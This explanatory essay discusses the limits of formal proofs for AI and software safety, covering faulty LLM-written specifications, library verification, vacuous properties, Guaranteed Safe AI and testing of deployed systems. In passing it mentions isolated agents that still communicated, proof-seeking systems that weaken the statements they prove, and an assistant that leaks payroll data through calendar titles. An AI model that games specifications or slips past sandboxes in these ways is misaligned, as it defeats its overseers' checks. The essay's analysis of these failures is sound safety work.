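Running a language model once on a prompt shows what it will write next time only if the whole calculation is repeatable. Always picking the most probable token does not guarantee this. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

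### Models of software that leave out the software

Proofs about ordinary software can also describe the wrong program, especially when a language model translates the code into a formal description. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that stores copies of its data on several computers and keeps the copies consistent using a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every formal check but had little to do with etcd's code.

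Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual program. A valid proof about one of these descriptions could still miss a bug that the programmers introduced when writing the real code.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating programs mechanically, using precise rules for each part of the programming language. Researchers can prove these rules correct once and reuse them. A check that takes less work is to run the formal description and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This can reveal differences but cannot prove that there are none. A third option is to prove properties of the compiled machine code directly, which also removes the need to trust the compiler.

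### Proofs about the libraries an agent uses

A proof about the office assistant's permissions assumes that the sandbox works and that every action passes through the scaffold. Isolation can fail. In the July 2026 OpenAI evaluation, METR found that supposedly isolated agents were able to communicate. A bug in an ordinary library could also break these assumptions. If the library that opens email attachments has a memory error, a specially made attachment might take control of the program and bypass its list of permitted tools.

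AI has made it much cheaper to prove that libraries lack such errors. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed generated inputs to one entry point of a library and check for crashes.

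According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned each test into a claim that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no series of tests could cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, whereas experts spent years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines.

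The proofs cover 239 entry points and do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. In some cases Claude first repaired bugs, so those proofs apply to the repaired code. None of the proofs shows that the output is correct, since a library that returned a blank page for every attachment could satisfy the same property.

The proof also uses a simplified environment, in which each program runs on a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's statement that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. The office assistant would therefore probably run a different compiled program from the one in the proof. Many of the bugs the proof rules out would also be absent from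 that program, but it could still contain bugs introduced by a different compiler or C library.

Leip's team at the security firm Zellic, working with V12, is trying to close this gap for x86, where the code can be much harder to analyse. For example, a function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four jumps in its simple RISC-V version, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the x86 version the team had to analyse. After about six weeks, the team published a proof that covers one program from launch to exit, including its start-up code.

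This proof also assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test system, the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. During start-up, the program may still crash or get stuck, but the proof limits what it can do. These conditions are narrow, but the team states them, so a user can check them against the computer that will run the program.

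Unverified parts of a system can make it fail even when the verified part is correct. Symbolic Software (2026), in a strongly critical account, describes a bug in an internal dependency of libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library. The bug made the library produce wrong outputs. The proof did not cover the faulty layer, but users still received the wrong outputs.

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writes that developers should document exactly what they have verified, against which specification, and under what assumptions. His company, which makes libcrux, began revising its documentation to do this. Gunton describes a project to verify the main components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs established strong security properties for parts of the system, but reviewers later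 found gaps beyond the known limitations.

The case for relying on proofs despite such failures is that they reduce how much people have to trust. As Leip argues, people can examine one proof checker and one model of a processor carefully, then reuse them for many programs. But a mistake in a shared model can affect every proof that uses it.

### True statements that fail to prevent harm

Tolmach and Klaus give an example of a proof that is valid but worthless. Researchers asked an AI system to translate the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language. The correct value is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system's translation required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement is true only because its condition can never be met.

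The same thing can happen to a safety property. Suppose an engineer writing a property for ACAS Xu enters a lower limit of 1,800 feet and an upper limit of 1,500 feet for the distance to the intruder. No input satisfies both limits, so a sound verifier can prove that every network has the property, including one that always steers towards the intruder.

Two simple checks catch many such mistakes. The engineer can use a solver to find an input that meets the conditions, and can run the verifier on a deliberately broken network to confirm that the network fails verification. Neither check helps if the property covers only some dangerous situations.

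Leaving the specification to an AI system adds risk, because a system rewarded for completing proofs can succeed by weakening the statement it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics were accepted by the proof assistant Lean 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. In another study they cite, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications.

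A system can satisfy a proven property and still cause the harm the property was meant to prevent. Suppose a company proves that its office assistant cannot send an outsider any email containing text written after the assistant opened a file. The company later gives the assistant a calendar tool. If customers can see the calendar, the assistant can put payroll figures in a meeting title without breaking the email rule. A better property would cover every channel that outsiders can read, but someone has to identify those channels.

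### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs from an AI system's outputs to their effects on the world. It describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

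For a collision avoidance system, the world model includes the equations of flight and the ways pilots may respond to an advisory. The specification might require the aircraft to stay 500 feet apart, and the verifier could be a reachability tool. For the office assistant, the world model would have to describe what people might do after reading its emails, and there are no comparable equations for that.

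Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a model does not give a strong guarantee about the physical world. The threats that worry people most involve biology and human society, which are too complex to model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Proving that a new molecule harms nobody, for example, would require a detailed model of every human body that might absorb it.

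Supporters reply that engineers already rely on models to design bridges and aircraft. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends guarantees that depend on a stated model rather than absolute ones. Such guarantees would be most practical for systems with a limited task and a well-understood environment.

A model can also give ranges instead of exact values for whatever is uncertain, such as wind speed or pilot response time, so that the proof covers every combination within those ranges. But wide ranges make the property harder to prove and may make it false. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, some starting states left the controller no way to keep the aircraft at the required distance.

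A monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements during use and switch to a simple backup controller when the two disagree. This could work for a power plant that can shut down safely, if the monitor notices the problem early enough. It would be of little use after an assistant has emailed a payroll file to a stranger, because switching controllers can't undo that.

The critics' argument is convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on how people interpret and use what it writes. The supporters' case is much stronger for controllers with known physics and for software with precise rules. Recent progress in AI-written proofs strengthens that case by making proofs easier to produce, but it does not provide a model of human society. Tolmach and Klaus argue that the main difficulty has moved from constructing proofs to choosing the right model, assumptions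 and specification.

### What tests of the deployed system can expose

If a proof and its premises are correct, the deployed system never violates the property. A single confirmed violation therefore shows a fault in the verifier, the match between the verified and deployed systems, or the assumptions about the environment. Tests run the actual program on the actual hardware, so they can reveal such faults even when nobody knows where to look.

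| Possible gap | Test that could expose it | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the verifier | Search for violations of properties it reported as proved | A violation on very few inputs |
| Different arithmetic | Run the network on the hardware and software in use | An order of addition that occurs only under unusual load |
| A faulty component | Try to break out of the sandbox or bypass the scaffold | A route that nobody tries |
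| The wrong property | Have people examine the results for any kind of harm | Harm that appears later or that reviewers do not recognise |

Szász and colleagues point out that a search for adversarial inputs is guaranteed to avoid false alarms about a deployed network only if it runs the deployed implementation. Testing a copy on a developer's laptop could find failures that never happen on the company's servers and miss others that happen only there.

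By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs can at best bound the violation rate at about one in 1,000. This is a weak bound for rare faults, but many faults in deployment are not rare. If someone forgot to turn on the sandbox's network restrictions, a single attempt to reach a forbidden address will reveal the mistake.

Testers also need to check for failures that the proved property doesn't cover. An automated test that checks only outgoing email would pass the assistant that put payroll figures in the customer calendar. A tester who plants a distinctive false salary in the payroll file, then searches everything outsiders can see, could find the leak without having thought of the calendar.
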